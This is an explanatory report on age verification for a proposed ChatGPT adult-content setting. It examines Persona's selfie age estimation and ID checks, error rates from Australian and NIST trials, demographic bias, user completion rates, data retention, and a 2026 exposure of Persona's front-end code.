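The assumption that the two checks err independently matters most for the gate that requires both. *A-GE* (2026), which uses fine details of people's movements to estimate whether they are over an age limit, gives some reason to doubt that assumption. For age limits from 14 to 21, the scores behind the system's wrong decisions were about 0.05 from its cutoff on average, while those behind its correct decisions were 0.14 to 0.23 away. If borderline scores mostly belong to people close to the age limit, a behavioral check and a face check would often misjudge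 the same 17-year-olds.

In the extreme case, every minor who could pass the selfie check would also pass the prediction. The three gates would then let in 12%, 5% and 5%, and requiring both checks would be no better than requiring proof alone. The truth is probably somewhere between this case and full independence. *A-GE* tested a single method, not two together, and a 14-year-old who writes like an adult may still look 14. Whether or not the checks are independent, for the same values of a and p, asking everyone for proof can never let in more minors than the fallback design, and requiring both can never let in more than requiring proof alone.

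OpenAI was unlikely to require both a prediction that the user is an adult and proof of age. Requiring both would keep out the 45 adults misjudged as minors even if they had valid passports, whereas OpenAI's existing system lets such adults correct the mistake.

The remaining options are the fallback design and proof from everyone. In this example, asking everyone for proof cuts the number of minors who get in by more than two thirds compared with the fallback design, but twenty times as many adults have to send a selfie or an ID. In practice, fewer adults would face the check, because those who didn't want Naughty chats would have no reason to take it. Asking everyone for proof is therefore easier to defend for a setting limited to sexual language than for ChatGPT as a whole.

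### What happens after someone verifies

Because OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once Persona has verified it, the choice of gate also affects how long a mistake lasts.

The 12% and the 5% are not quite comparable, because some minors who get in through a wrong prediction might lose access over time. A later prediction can move their accounts to the teen version, which would presumably turn Naughty chats off. Minors who fool the selfie check face no later prediction, so they would tend to keep access.

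A verified account that a parent shares with a child has the same problem. OpenAI would at least keep looking for signs of a child on an unverified account, although Common Sense Media's test suggests it might take a long time to notice one.

Requiring proof of age from everyone who wants the setting would make this worse. OpenAI currently stops predicting age once an account is verified, so it would stop on every account with Naughty chats turned on, where a child's later use would matter most. It could keep predicting age while the setting was on and ask for a new selfie if the account began to look like a minor's. But OpenAI offers verification to people who don't want it to predict their age, and anyone who wanted the setting would lose that choice.

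Without further predictions, correcting a false acceptance depends largely on the minor. OpenAI has a procedure for teenagers it moves to the adult version too soon, but only the teenager can complete the age check, and OpenAI advises parents who spot the mistake to talk to their child about doing so. ChatGPT warns the teenager about a week before the change and notifies a parent who has linked accounts. If it has treated a minor as an adult from the start, there is no change, so the parent gets no warning.

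## How a selfie is turned into an age

Some people who wanted Naughty chats would have had to take Persona's selfie check, however OpenAI had chosen to restrict the setting. Outsiders know more about this check than about age prediction, because Persona has published a description of its software and some error figures, and a trial funded by the Australian government tested it in 2025.

### From the camera to a number

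OpenAI asks for a "live selfie", which the user takes in real time with a phone or webcam. Persona describes how its age estimation product handles one. While the user lines up the shot, software checks the lighting, the sharpness and the size of the face, and suggests adjustments if needed. It then takes the picture and sends it to Persona's servers, where a model estimates the person's age. Persona's system then applies the rule its customer has chosen.

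The table sets the usual steps of a face-based age check beside what Persona discloses about its own.

| Step | General practice | What Persona discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The user takes a selfie | Checks for light, blur and face size, with live advice |
| Liveness check | Software tests whether the camera sees a live person | It uses one and scores the likelihood of a fake, but gives no details |
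| Face detection | Software finds the face and usually crops and straightens it | Only the check on face size, which implies this step |
| Age estimation | A trained model turns the image into a number | The type of model and the amount of training data |
| Comparison | Software compares the number with a threshold | The customer sets the threshold |

Persona's model is a convolutional neural network, a common choice for images. It passes small filters over the picture to pick out edges and textures, combines these into larger patterns and outputs an estimated age. Developers train the network on photographs of people whose ages they know, rather than writing rules about wrinkles or jawlines. A training program repeatedly makes small adjustments to the network to bring its estimates closer to the correct ages. Persona says it used more than a million images, which it and an unnamed technology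 partner collected with consent, and that it never trains the model on selfies from its customers' users.

More photographs can't remove every error, because people of the same age don't all look the same age, and teenagers go through puberty at different times. If strangers take a 17-year-old for 20, the software will probably estimate an age near 20 too.

The testing laboratory iBeta certified Persona's liveness check at Levels 1 and 2 of the international standard for detecting fakes, according to the Australian Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Age Estimation Test Report* on Persona (2025). *X-rated Compliance Theater* (Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari, 2026) found that none of the face-scan providers it tested on adult websites in Europe withstood every attack, though it does not list Persona among them.

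Face recognition compares two photos to decide whether they show the same person, while age estimation needs only one. Developers build and train networks differently for the two tasks, according to *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation Age Estimation*, a report from the US standards institute NIST. A selfie can still identify someone whatever software analyzes it, so Persona classifies selfies as personally identifiable information.

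OpenAI has not published the threshold it uses for ChatGPT, so nobody outside the two companies can work out how many minors pass the selfie check or how many adults fail it.

### Why a threshold of 18 fails near 18

Companies usually describe an age estimator's accuracy by its mean absolute error, which is the average gap between people's estimated and real ages, regardless of whether each estimate is too high or too low. If the software estimates one 20-year-old to be 17 and another to be 23, the mean absolute error is three years, even though the estimates average 20.

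An error of that size makes a threshold of 18 unreliable for anyone close to 18. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and are as likely to be too high as too low. A mean absolute error of three years then corresponds to a standard deviation, σ, of 3 × √(π/2), or about 3.8 years. The probability that a person of age a reaches a threshold T is

p(pass) = 1 − Φ((T − a) / σ),

where Φ has the same meaning as in the earlier formula for hand photos. For someone who has just turned 17, a threshold of 18 is only 0.27 standard deviations away, so about 40% of such people would pass. The table gives the results for other ages and thresholds.

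| Threshold | 17-year-olds who pass | 20-year-olds who fail | 25-year-olds who fail | 30-year-olds who fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 40% | 30% | 3% | under 1% |
| 21 | 14% | 60% | 14% | 1% |
| 25 | 2% | 91% | 50% | 9% |

A threshold of 25 keeps out nearly all the 17-year-olds, but it also turns away 91% of the 20-year-olds and half of the 25-year-olds.

If developers halved the mean error to 1.5 years, 30% of 17-year-olds would still pass a threshold of 18, because they are only a year below it. The improvement would help much more at a threshold of 21, where the share of 17-year-olds who pass would fall from 14% to 2%, but 70% of 20-year-olds would still fail.

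A buffer is the margin between the legal age and a higher threshold. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part D Age Estimation* (2025) calls it a "fundamental misunderstanding" to expect software to enforce an exact age without either a buffer or some tolerance for error. In its example, a service for adults admits people whose estimated age is 21 or over, refuses those estimated to be under 15, and asks everyone in between for another kind of proof. Across the age estimation products in the trial, underage people were rarely passed once the threshold reached 21 or 22.

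The other proof is often an ID. A 20-year-old can't change how old they look, but a passport shows their date of birth. According to its help page, OpenAI accepts a government ID from people who can't take a selfie. It's unclear from the page whether someone who fails the selfie check can always try an ID next.

The trial's general report also summarizes the draft international standard on age assurance, which does not recommend face-based estimation as the only method for high-risk uses. A setting for sexual language might count as a high-risk use, which would be another reason to let users verify their age with ID.

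### What happened when Australia tested Persona

Between April and June 2025, evaluators for the Age Assurance Technology Trial sent 2,222 face images to Persona's software and compared its estimates with the people's real ages. They used no buffer because they wanted to test the estimates themselves.

The next table gives the results for ages 13 to 20. For comparison, it includes the mean error across six providers from the trial's general report, which left out two that performed badly.

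| Real age | Images sent to Persona | Persona's mean error, in years | Six providers' mean error, in years | Share Persona estimated at 18 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 211 | 1.42 | 2.76 | 5% |
| 14 | 226 | 1.68 | 2.91 | 8% |
| 15 | 72 | 1.68 | 3.02 | 10% |
| 16 | 135 | 1.38 | 2.70 | 34% |
| 17 | 167 | 1.53 | 2.41 | 53% |
| 18 | 360 | 1.41 | 2.33 | 74% |
| 19 | 353 | 1.41 | 2.16 | 63% |
| 20 | 204 | 1.65 | 2.27 | 75% |

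Persona's mean errors are well below the group's, yet its software barely distinguished 17-year-olds from 19-year-olds at a threshold of 18. More than half of the 17-year-olds passed, and more than a third of the 19-year-olds failed. The pass rate did not reach 96% until age 21. Oddly, 19-year-olds passed less often than 18-year-olds, and the evaluators don't explain why. The photographs for the two ages may have come from different batches.

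The result for 17-year-olds is also worse than the mean error alone would predict. If the errors followed a bell curve, with a mean error of 1.5 years and overestimates as likely as underestimates, about 30% of people who had just turned 17 would pass, as would about 40% of those halfway to 18. The measured pass rate was 53%, which suggests that the software tended to overestimate their ages.

Persona's software estimated an age of 18 or over for 168 (21%) of the 811 images of people aged 13 to 17. The comparison of possible gates for Naughty chats assumed that 5% of minors would pass the selfie or ID check. If 21% passed instead, the fallback design would let in about 30% of the minors who tried, and a gate that asked everyone for a selfie would let in 21%. These figures apply only if OpenAI used a threshold of exactly 18 and its users had the same mix of ages as the trial. A threshold above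 18 would lower them.

Persona recommends a buffer of 2.5 to 3 years, which for adult content means a threshold of about 21. The Australian evaluators wanted at least two to three years. Neither has published Persona's error rates at 21, but the trial did report results for lower thresholds. It found that 3% of 12-year-olds passed a threshold of 16 and 8% of 14-year-olds passed a threshold of 18. Both groups were four years too young, as 17-year-olds would be at a threshold of 21. If 17-year-olds fared similarly, between 3% and 8% would pass. The true figure could be higher, since Persona's estimates become less precise as people get older.

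Persona reports that with a threshold of 25, no one under 18 passed. About 98% of people aged 18 to 20 also fell short, so they would have needed an ID.

Buffers also don't stop very large mistakes. In its account of the Australian trial, Persona mentions a 15-year-old Indigenous participant whom the software estimated to be 62. One such mistake barely changes an average over thousands of people, but it would get that teenager past any threshold a service might use. It also seems to conflict with Persona's figure of 0% of minors estimated to be 25 or over, unless that figure came from other data or Persona rounded it down.

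The trial also tested the software in schools, where students took the check themselves. 59% of 17-year-olds and about a third of 16-year-olds passed as adults. These figures add little independent evidence, because the main test reused images from the schools and only 22 students were 17, fewer than the 30 the evaluators considered necessary for a reliable result. Persona rated its product at the highest of nine levels of technical readiness, but the evaluators rated it one level lower and suggested further validation before full commercial use.

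In Persona's own benchmark, which used about 200,000 images from an outside partner, the mean error was 1.77 years for ages 13 to 17, 2.30 for ages 18 to 24 and 3.63 for ages 25 to 70. The larger error for older adults is mostly harmless when the check is only for adulthood, because a 45-year-old whose age is estimated at 38 still passes.

If ChatGPT's selfie check is a fallback for people whom age prediction has classed as minors, the adults who take it probably aren't a typical mix. They are likely to include many students and others who use ChatGPT as teenagers do. Many of them would be 18 to 20, the ages at which the check would be least reliable for adults. Without any buffer, Persona's software failed between 25% and 37% of adults of those ages in Australia.

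### What NIST's tests add

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, runs an ongoing public comparison of age estimators. Participation is voluntary, and developers can submit new software every four months. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) describes the first round, which used about 11 million photographs from four US government collections: visa photos from Mexico, police mugshots, portraits from immigration offices and pictures of travelers at the border.

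NIST's tests measure only the model that estimates age. They don't cover attempts to deceive the software, or sessions in which a person can adjust the camera and try again. A company's full selfie check could do better or worse than its model does in these tests.

Picture quality clearly affects the accuracy of age estimates. Border officers take their photos with a webcam, often with the traveler's head at an angle or in poor light, while the immigration portraits have a plain background and no eyeglasses. In the August 2025 version of the report, software from the company Cognitec had a mean error of 2.5 years on the portraits of 18- to 24-year-olds and 3.1 years on the border photos. Persona's checks for blur and lighting should help with this, though they can't make a phone selfie as uniform as an official portrait.

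Estimates can also differ between pictures of the same person. To study this, NIST bought some of the self-portraits that the artist Noah Kalina has taken almost every day since 2000, in which his hair, the light and the background vary. Someone close to an age threshold could get a different result with a second selfie.

Hanaoka and colleagues warn that mean absolute error is the wrong measure for an age gate, because it doesn't show how many estimates are far too high. One of their alternatives, Challenge 25, counts how many people aged 14 to 17 the software estimates to be over 25. It is named after the shop policy of asking anyone who looks under 25 for ID.

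In the May 15, 2026 update, the German company Dermalog had the lowest rate, at 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. Even with a seven-year buffer, the best software on this measure passed roughly one minor in 60.

The best mean error on the same collection of visa photos fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 in 2024. For ages 13 to 16, Yoti had the best result in October 2024, at 1.88 years, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*. Persona's figure of 1.77 years for ages 13 to 17 doesn't show that its software is better, because it comes from different photographs and a slightly different age group.

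Persona names NIST among the organizations that have evaluated its age checks but gives no NIST results. The August 2025 report lists no software under Persona's name, and Biometric Update's coverage of the February and May 2026 updates doesn't mention Persona among the entrants. Persona may be referring to another NIST evaluation, or its technology partner may have entered the software under the partner's name. Either way, the public NIST figures can't be matched to the check ChatGPT uses.

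### Skin tone, sex and origin

The Australian evaluators sorted people into three groups by skin tone, using the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin from Type I (palest) to Type VI (darkest). The table gives Persona's results at a threshold of 18.

| Skin type | Images | Mean error, in years | Minors who passed | Adults who failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I–II | 989 | 1.39 | 14% | 28% |
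| III–IV | 1,027 | 1.52 | 17% | 24% |
| V–VI | 206 | 1.95 | 23% | 10% |

The darker the skin, the more often minors passed and the less often adults failed. The most likely explanation is that the software tended to estimate higher ages for people with darker skin. That spares adults a request for ID but leaves more children unprotected. Persona writes that the bias in some cases "favored darker skin tones", citing better accuracy at adult age gates, but this overlooks the minors who passed. However, the darkest group is small, and differences in the groups' ages could explain part of the pattern.

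Darker skin reflects less light, so a camera records less detail for the software to analyze, and developers have often had too few dark-skinned faces in their training data. Across all the providers it tested, the Age Assurance Technology Trial found a mean error of 3.01 years for the group with the darkest skin and 2.55 for the group with the lightest. It judged the difference acceptable under a rule that allows a gap of about 20% from the average. The rule compares only the size of the errors, so it can't detect whether the software makes one group seem older and another younger, which determines who passes an age check.

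Persona prefers to compare people by self-reported race. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, its mean errors were highest for South Asians, at 2.72 years for women and 2.86 for men. The lowest were 1.90 for Black women and 2.04 for White men. Persona calls such differences relatively small. That is fair for ages 13 to 17, where every group's mean error is between 1.59 and 1.91 years, but for ages 18 to 24 the highest figure for each sex is about 40% above the lowest.

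NIST's tests show similar unevenness in other companies' software. In May 2026, Entrust's Onfido model wrongly put 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men below the age limit. Those were the lowest and second-lowest rates any developer had achieved, so the gap isn't a sign of poor software. NIST has no record of ethnicity for its photographs, so it uses region of birth instead. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reported that ROC had the best mean errors in February for South Asian women (2.5 years), West African men (2.5) and West African women (2.9).

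Hanaoka and colleagues found no algorithm that was best for everyone. The rankings changed with sex, region of birth and image quality, so a company that switches providers may reduce errors for some users and increase them for others.

The evidence is especially thin for Indigenous Australians. Persona's software failed only one manual test, at the gate for age 13, where its estimate of a Torres Strait Islander's age was off by three to four years. The trial found no consistent sign that such products work worse for First Nations people, but by its own account its samples were too small to settle the question. It also reported that First Nations people, recent migrants and younger users are less likely than others to have official ID. An adult in one of those groups may therefore have no document to correct a wrong estimate.

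## How the ID check works

An official document can prove the age of an adult who looks too young for the selfie check, but only if the document is genuine and belongs to the person using it.

### What users have to submit

OpenAI says the documents Persona accepts include passports, driver's licenses, national ID cards, residency permits and employment authorization cards. The document must be government-issued, valid and easy to read. The user uploads a photo of it that clearly shows their full name, date of birth and face. Before uploading it, they can cover ID numbers, such as a Social Security number.

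These rules exclude birth certificates, which have no photo, and most student cards, which aren't issued by a government. An existing copy of a passport might fail too. OpenAI lists scans, screenshots and digital copies among the common reasons for rejection in a separate check for organizations that use its API, though ChatGPT's check may have different rules.

The list of accepted documents depends on the country, as does the choice between a selfie and an ID. Users see which documents they can use only after they start.

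OpenAI describes a separate procedure only for Italy, where Persona may ask users for both a live selfie and ID. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* adds that Italian users have a deadline, and that OpenAI can deactivate the accounts of those who miss it. They can regain access by passing a check from another company, Stripe, but an adult who also wants to leave ChatGPT for Teens must then verify again with Persona.

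The two routes may also differ in speed. OpenAI's *What happens after I submit my ID for age verification?* estimates a few hours for documents sent through Stripe, while Persona's *Government ID* advertises that most decisions take 5 to 10 seconds.

### Three questions about one document

An ID check has to answer three questions, and a different step answers each one.

| Question | Step that answers it | How a minor could exploit a failure |
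|---|---|---|
| Is the document authentic? | Software examines the photo of the document for signs of forgery | With a fake ID or an altered date of birth |
| Is its owner old enough? | Software reads the date of birth and compares the age with the limit | With their own ID, if the software misreads the date |
| Does it belong to this person? | Software compares a live selfie with the photo on the document | With a parent's or older sibling's ID |

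The second question is the easiest because software can calculate an exact age from a date of birth. It needs no buffer around 18, so people pass from their 18th birthday onward.

Persona's customers decide which checks a user must pass. Persona's *What are Verification Checks?* shows an ID that fails three checks: it has expired, the software can't find a barcode because nobody photographed the back, and other accounts have already used the same ID. Only the expiry date forces the user to try again, because the customer in the example has made the other two checks optional. OpenAI hasn't published which checks it will require. For Naughty chats, the check for repeated use might reveal that several teenagers had borrowed one adult's license, but it would work only while Persona kept some record of the earlier uses.

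OpenAI tells people without a camera to try another device. Those who can't take a selfie at all can upload a government ID instead. This helps some adults but leaves open the third question, whether the ID belongs to the person uploading it, because Persona has no live face to compare with the document. A real passport would pass the first two tests whoever uploaded it, so a teenager with a picture of a parent's passport might get through. OpenAI doesn't describe any other test of ownership for these users, though Persona could apply one.

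### Spotting a fake

The US Department of Homeland Security tested seven document-checking systems in 2025, using genuine IDs from Maryland and California and fakes from one of its laboratories. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reported that five of the seven accepted too many fakes and four rejected too many genuine IDs. One system rejected more than 97% of genuine IDs and accepted more than 10% of fakes. Another rejected only 0.6% of genuine IDs but accepted 13.8% of fakes.

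ID checks can be accurate. The software company Microblink reports in *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification* that it accepted 0.88% of the fakes and rejected 3.15% of the genuine IDs. It also reports that it was the only company to stay under the department's 10% limit on every measure.

The department's results don't name the companies, so we can't tell from them how Persona performed or whether it took part. The test also covered IDs from only two US states, while Persona handles documents from more than 200 countries and territories.

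Lueks and colleagues point out that reading an ID's contents from its electronic chip can be more reliable than reading them from a picture. OpenAI's instructions mention only a photo.

### Matching a face to a document

Persona uses one-to-one face matching, which compares the selfie with the photo on the ID. It doesn't search a collection of faces to find out who someone is. The software turns each face into a "facial map" of features, such as the distance between the eyes, and compares the two maps (Persona, 2022). Such software usually produces a similarity score and accepts the pair if the score reaches a threshold.

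The face comparison can make two kinds of error. In a false match, it accepts pictures of two different people as the same person, which could let a minor use someone else's ID. In a false non-match, it rejects two pictures of the same person, which turns away the ID's real owner. Raising the similarity threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

NIST, the US standards institute that also tests age estimation, measures both errors. To make the products comparable, it fixes the false match rate and reports how many genuine pairs each product rejects. The table's figures come from Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026), which summarizes NIST's results as of October 19, 2026. Neurotechnology itself takes part in the tests.

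| Photos compared | False match rate | Genuine pairs rejected, best product | Genuine pairs rejected, median product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa photo and border webcam photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Police photos taken at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Border webcam photo and photo from an unattended kiosk | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

Poor photos cause far more problems here than old ones. In many of the kiosk photos the face points downward, and in some the camera cut off part of it. However, the result for old photos may not hold for the youngest adults, because everyone in the police photos was an adult, while an 18-year-old's passport may show them at 13.

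Homeland Security's test, which compared selfies with IDs, is closer to what ChatGPT's users do. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that the test involved 1,632 volunteers, three models of smartphone and systems from 16 companies. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten systems met the department's minimum standards and five met its stricter goals. Three systems rejected more than half of the pairs in which the selfie and the ID showed the same person. Some systems failed earlier, when cropping the face from the picture of the ID.

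The test also compared people with others of similar demographics, which made the median system's false match rate about 11 times higher. Only seven of the 16 systems had an acceptable rate in these comparisons. One of the better ones, from the company Shufti, made 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons, or one in 5,000.

A teenager would probably borrow an ID from somebody who looks similar, and siblings may resemble each other more than the pairs in this test did. Even at 100 times Shufti's figure, a sibling's ID would work only 2% of the time. Persona's face scan, with no buffer, passed 21% of the minors in the Australian trial. A good ID check with a selfie is therefore much harder for a minor to pass alone than the face scan.

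### Adults who can't use it

About 2.6 million adult US citizens, or roughly 1%, have no government-issued photo ID, according to *Who Couldn't Verify Their Citizenship and Identity*, which the University of Maryland's Center for Democracy and Civic Engagement based on its own surveys.

CDCE estimates that over 20 million people lack a driver's license, including 18% of Black people, 15% of Hispanic people and 30% of Black people aged 18 to 29. PolitiFact cites a 2023 survey in which 9% of adult citizens had no unexpired license. Persona also accepts passports and other IDs, so these figures overstate how many people lack an ID they could use for ChatGPT. The number may still be higher than 2.6 million, because OpenAI requires a valid document and some people's only ID may have expired.

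Other adults have an ID that Persona doesn't accept in their country, or one too damaged for its software to read. Users who fail repeatedly can also run out of attempts, after which OpenAI directs them to its support staff.

Some accounts can't start the check, even if a fault in the mobile apps shows their owners the "Verify age" option. In November 2026, OpenAI advised users to test their eligibility by signing in through a web browser and opening the verification page. If Persona's process started, the account was eligible. OpenAI planned to fix the fault by removing the misleading option, so these users still wouldn't be able to verify. OpenAI doesn't explain what makes an account ineligible.

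Most adults without a usable ID would have lost little. They could have kept using ChatGPT without Naughty chats, and some could have passed the face scan instead. Where the law requires verification to use ChatGPT at all, they could lose the whole service.

### ID or face scan

The ID check gives a more certain answer than a face scan but takes more effort. *Age Assurance Online* (2026), a technical assessment by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, rates the basic accuracy of physical IDs as high and notes that face scans reject many people who are old enough. For an ID check, the user has to find and photograph a document, and usually take a selfie as well.

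An ID check also reveals more than a face scan. The scan gives the checker only a picture of the user's face, while an ID adds their name, date of birth and often their address. KGI describes digital IDs that can confirm someone is old enough without sharing other details, but most places don't yet offer them for age checks.

Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) recorded more than 69 million age checks on 32 services in the UK in the second half of 2025. Face scans and photo-ID matching were the most common types, according to the law firm RPC's *Online Safety*. This doesn't show which method people prefer, because the services decide what to offer.

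Lueks and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether people are more comfortable showing an ID or having their face scanned. They cite a 2024 Australian survey in which two-thirds of adults were comfortable showing an official ID, compared with 38% for a face scan or voice print. Elsewhere in the same paper, they write that the Australian study found people more comfortable with face scans than with giving an ID document. They don't explain the contradiction. People may feel differently about showing a card and handing over a copy, but the percentages are the more specific evidence, and they favor the ID.

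Other surveys suggest that people are reluctant to send an ID online. Lueks and colleagues cite a US survey in which two-thirds of respondents were uncomfortable uploading an ID to a social media company. In a UK poll, only 37% said they would show proof of age for social media and 19% for a dating app, though large majorities supported age checks in principle.

The best evidence of what people actually do when asked to verify their age comes from an experiment with 1,635 adults, *Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification Mechanisms Through A Deceptive Experiment* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers invited people to watch clips from R-rated romantic films, then randomly assigned each one a type of age check from an invented company called AgeGuardian. The check looked real, but no pictures left the participants' devices.

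Of those asked for a face scan, 51% completed it, compared with 23% for the basic ID upload. ID upload completion was 24% with a promise to use the data only for age verification, and 27% with an added promise to delete it, but neither difference was statistically significant. When the ID check included a liveness check, as ChatGPT's normally does, 18% completed it. Of those asked only to tick a box confirming their age, 99% did so.

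The experiment measured willingness to complete each check, not preference, because nobody chose between a face scan and an ID. Some participants may not have had an ID with them, and none had heard of AgeGuardian. ChatGPT's users might trust a company OpenAI chose, though some would hesitate to link their legal name to an account they use for sexual conversations.

More people complete a face scan than an ID check, but the scan wrongly rejects many of the youngest adults. In Australia, with a threshold of 18, Persona's software passed between 63% and 75% of people aged 18 to 20. If 51% of them agreed to a scan, between 32% and 38% would get in, still more than the 18% who would complete an ID check with a liveness test. At a threshold of 25, the software passed only about 2% of that age group, so the scan would admit about 1%. These estimates are rough because they combine results from different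 groups of people, but they suggest that a stricter face scan would make young adults much more dependent on having an ID and being willing to send it.

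## What Persona keeps and what OpenAI learns

OpenAI promises that Persona deletes the selfies and ID photos from age checks within a week and that OpenAI never receives them. The companies' privacy terms largely support both promises. But the promises don't cover some of the other data an age check produces, or ChatGPT conversations, which a setting for sexual language would have made more sensitive.

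### From the upload to the account

Persona checks a selfie or ID and sends the result to OpenAI. OpenAI says it receives only "your date of birth or an age prediction", and that Persona deletes the picture within seven days of verification.

OpenAI only needs to know that a user is over 18 to unlock a setting for adults, not their date of birth. The date lets OpenAI move a teenager's account to the adult version when they turn 18, but for an adult it only adds a verified personal detail to the account.

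Under Persona's *Processor Privacy Policy* (2026), the company by default deletes all personal data from an age check as soon as there is an outcome, so OpenAI's promised seven days are probably an upper limit. The chat platform Discord, which tested Persona in the UK in January 2026, also told users that their information might be stored for up to seven days. But Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, told Fortune that the company had deleted each person's data immediately after verification (Gioino, 2026, *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*).

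| Data | Held by | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Selfie or picture of an ID | Persona | Seven days after verification, according to OpenAI; immediate deletion by default, according to Persona |
| Facial measurements used only to estimate age | Persona | Immediate deletion once there is an outcome |
| Facial measurements used to match a selfie to an ID | Persona | Immediate deletion by default, but longer storage if the customer requests it to deal with fraud |
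| IP address, device details and approximate location | Persona | Same default and exception; OpenAI's seven-day promise doesn't mention them |
| Date of birth or predicted age | OpenAI | No fixed period |
| Chats | OpenAI | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions |

Persona's most important exception is for fraud. A customer such as OpenAI can have Persona keep "certain data" for longer, but must disclose this when the user consents. OpenAI's help page doesn't mention a longer period, so users would have to look for one on the consent screen.

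OpenAI also counts the seven days from verification, but doesn't explain what happens to people who don't complete it. Persona's default should cover someone who fails, because failing counts as an outcome. It's less clear when the seven days start for someone who uploads a passport and then closes the window before finishing.

Persona may disclose facial scans in response to a warrant or subpoena. Deleting the scans quickly is good protection, but an order could arrive before the deletion. Persona may also process biometric data on servers run by Amazon, Google and MongoDB, and check people's details with outside sources such as credit bureaus and mobile carriers. That list of companies and sources covers every method Persona offers, while OpenAI's page mentions only the selfie and the ID. Persona says it doesn't sell personal data or use it to train AI.

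Because Persona acts on OpenAI's instructions, it refers people who want to see or correct their data to OpenAI. Under Persona's policy, US residents also agree not to join a class action against the company, including over facial scans.

OpenAI's promise never to receive the ID depends on how the two companies have set up the check. In *We need to talk about org verification*, a complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, a user pointed to Persona documentation describing how customers can retrieve the details of a government ID check. This suggests that OpenAI's policy, rather than a technical barrier, keeps it from receiving the IDs. The complaint was about organization verification, though, and doesn't show that OpenAI retrieves IDs from age checks.

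### Identity checks for developers

That forum complaint was about identity verification for developers who use OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes these checks and states that it doesn't cover age verification. Verifying can unlock certain products and models. Developers may have to submit an original ID and a selfie, and each person can verify only one account or organization. To enforce that limit, somebody has to keep a record of who has already verified. OpenAI's page on age checks includes no such limit.

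Confusing the age check with identity verification makes the age check look worse than the evidence supports. The developer who complained quoted Persona's three-year limit for keeping facial scans, which comes from its identity verification terms.

Song gave three different retention periods in emails to a security researcher who uses the name Celeste and who published the full exchange in *the watchers, pt. 2* (Celeste, 2026). Song wrote that Persona lets no customer keep data for more than three years and that OpenAI's own limit is one year, but that Persona schedules deletion immediately after an age check. The one-year limit presumably applies to developers' identity checks.

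### What researchers found in February 2026

Celeste had come to Song's attention on February 16, 2026, ten days before Android Authority revealed Naughty chats. L33tz's *Hackers Expose Age-Verification Software Powering Surveillance Web* reports that Celeste and two colleagues had been looking for a way around Discord's age check. Instead, they found 2,456 of Persona's files, which anyone could open without a password, at a web address intended for the company's US government business.

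The files contained front-end code, the part of a web service that runs in the user's browser. Companies usually compress this code before publishing it, which makes it hard to read. Persona had left source maps on the server, and these turn the compressed code back into what its engineers wrote. Front-end code shows which screens and options a service has, but it doesn't contain the customer database.

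The researchers counted 269 kinds of check. Persona's software could compare a selfie with pictures of politicians and people on watchlists, and score the similarity. It could search for damaging news about a person in 14 categories, including terrorism and espionage. Other checks looked for repeated poses, similar backgrounds in different people's selfies and something called a "suspicious entity". The code also included forms for reporting suspicious financial activity to FinCEN, a bureau of the US Treasury, and its Canadian counterpart, FINTRAC.

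Much of this is ordinary software for banks, which have to check customers against sanctions lists and report suspected money laundering. Even L33tz, whose article is highly critical of Persona, calls the financial functions "nothing spectacular" for a program of that kind. The surprise was that a company checking teenagers' ages for a chat app also sold banking software.

Song told Gioino that the 269 checks were options and that no client would necessarily need all of them. Persona later made the stronger claim that no customer uses every check, according to an update to Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026). The code doesn't show whether this is true because, as Song explained, the front end contains every feature on the platform, including many that a particular customer can't use.

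### What the findings meant for ChatGPT users

The claims about OpenAI also relied on public records of website security certificates. These listed the address openai-watchlistdb.withpersona.com, which had been active since November 2023. Celeste noted that this was 18 months before OpenAI publicly disclosed any identity checks. The address had its own server, separate from Persona's shared systems.

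The exposed files came from a test site on Persona's government domain, not from that server, so they couldn't show what the OpenAI service did. Some coverage didn't make this clear. L33tz, for example, calls the OpenAI address the "publicly exposed domain". It also quotes the researchers' claim that the company had gone from checking a federal watchlist to "creating the watchlist of all users themselves", but a server's name is weak evidence for that.

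DL News reported an allegation that Persona was sending OpenAI customers' data, including cryptocurrency addresses, to federal agencies. It also quoted the researchers describing Persona as the company that takes "your passport photo when you sign up for ChatGPT". Most people never give ChatGPT a passport photo, and OpenAI lets people keep using the teen version without verifying their age.

| Subject | What code or public records show | Allegation about OpenAI's users | Persona's answer |
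|---|---|---|---|
| Watchlist screening by face | Persona's software can do it | Their selfies go through it | OpenAI does not use faces for watchlist screening |
| The OpenAI watchlist service | It has had a web address since November 2023 | OpenAI was building a watchlist of its own users | It compares names, birth dates and countries with public sanctions lists and stores nothing |
| Reports to financial agencies | Persona's software has forms for them | Persona passes their data to FinCEN | No data it processes for OpenAI goes to FinCEN or FINTRAC through Persona |

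No published evidence shows any of these things happening in a ChatGPT age check. But Song confirmed that OpenAI screens people against sanctions lists, which requires no selfie. Persona advertises that OpenAI "screens millions of users each month" and automatically screens 99% of them, which probably refers to this service. An adult who has never taken an age check may therefore have had their details compared with a sanctions list.

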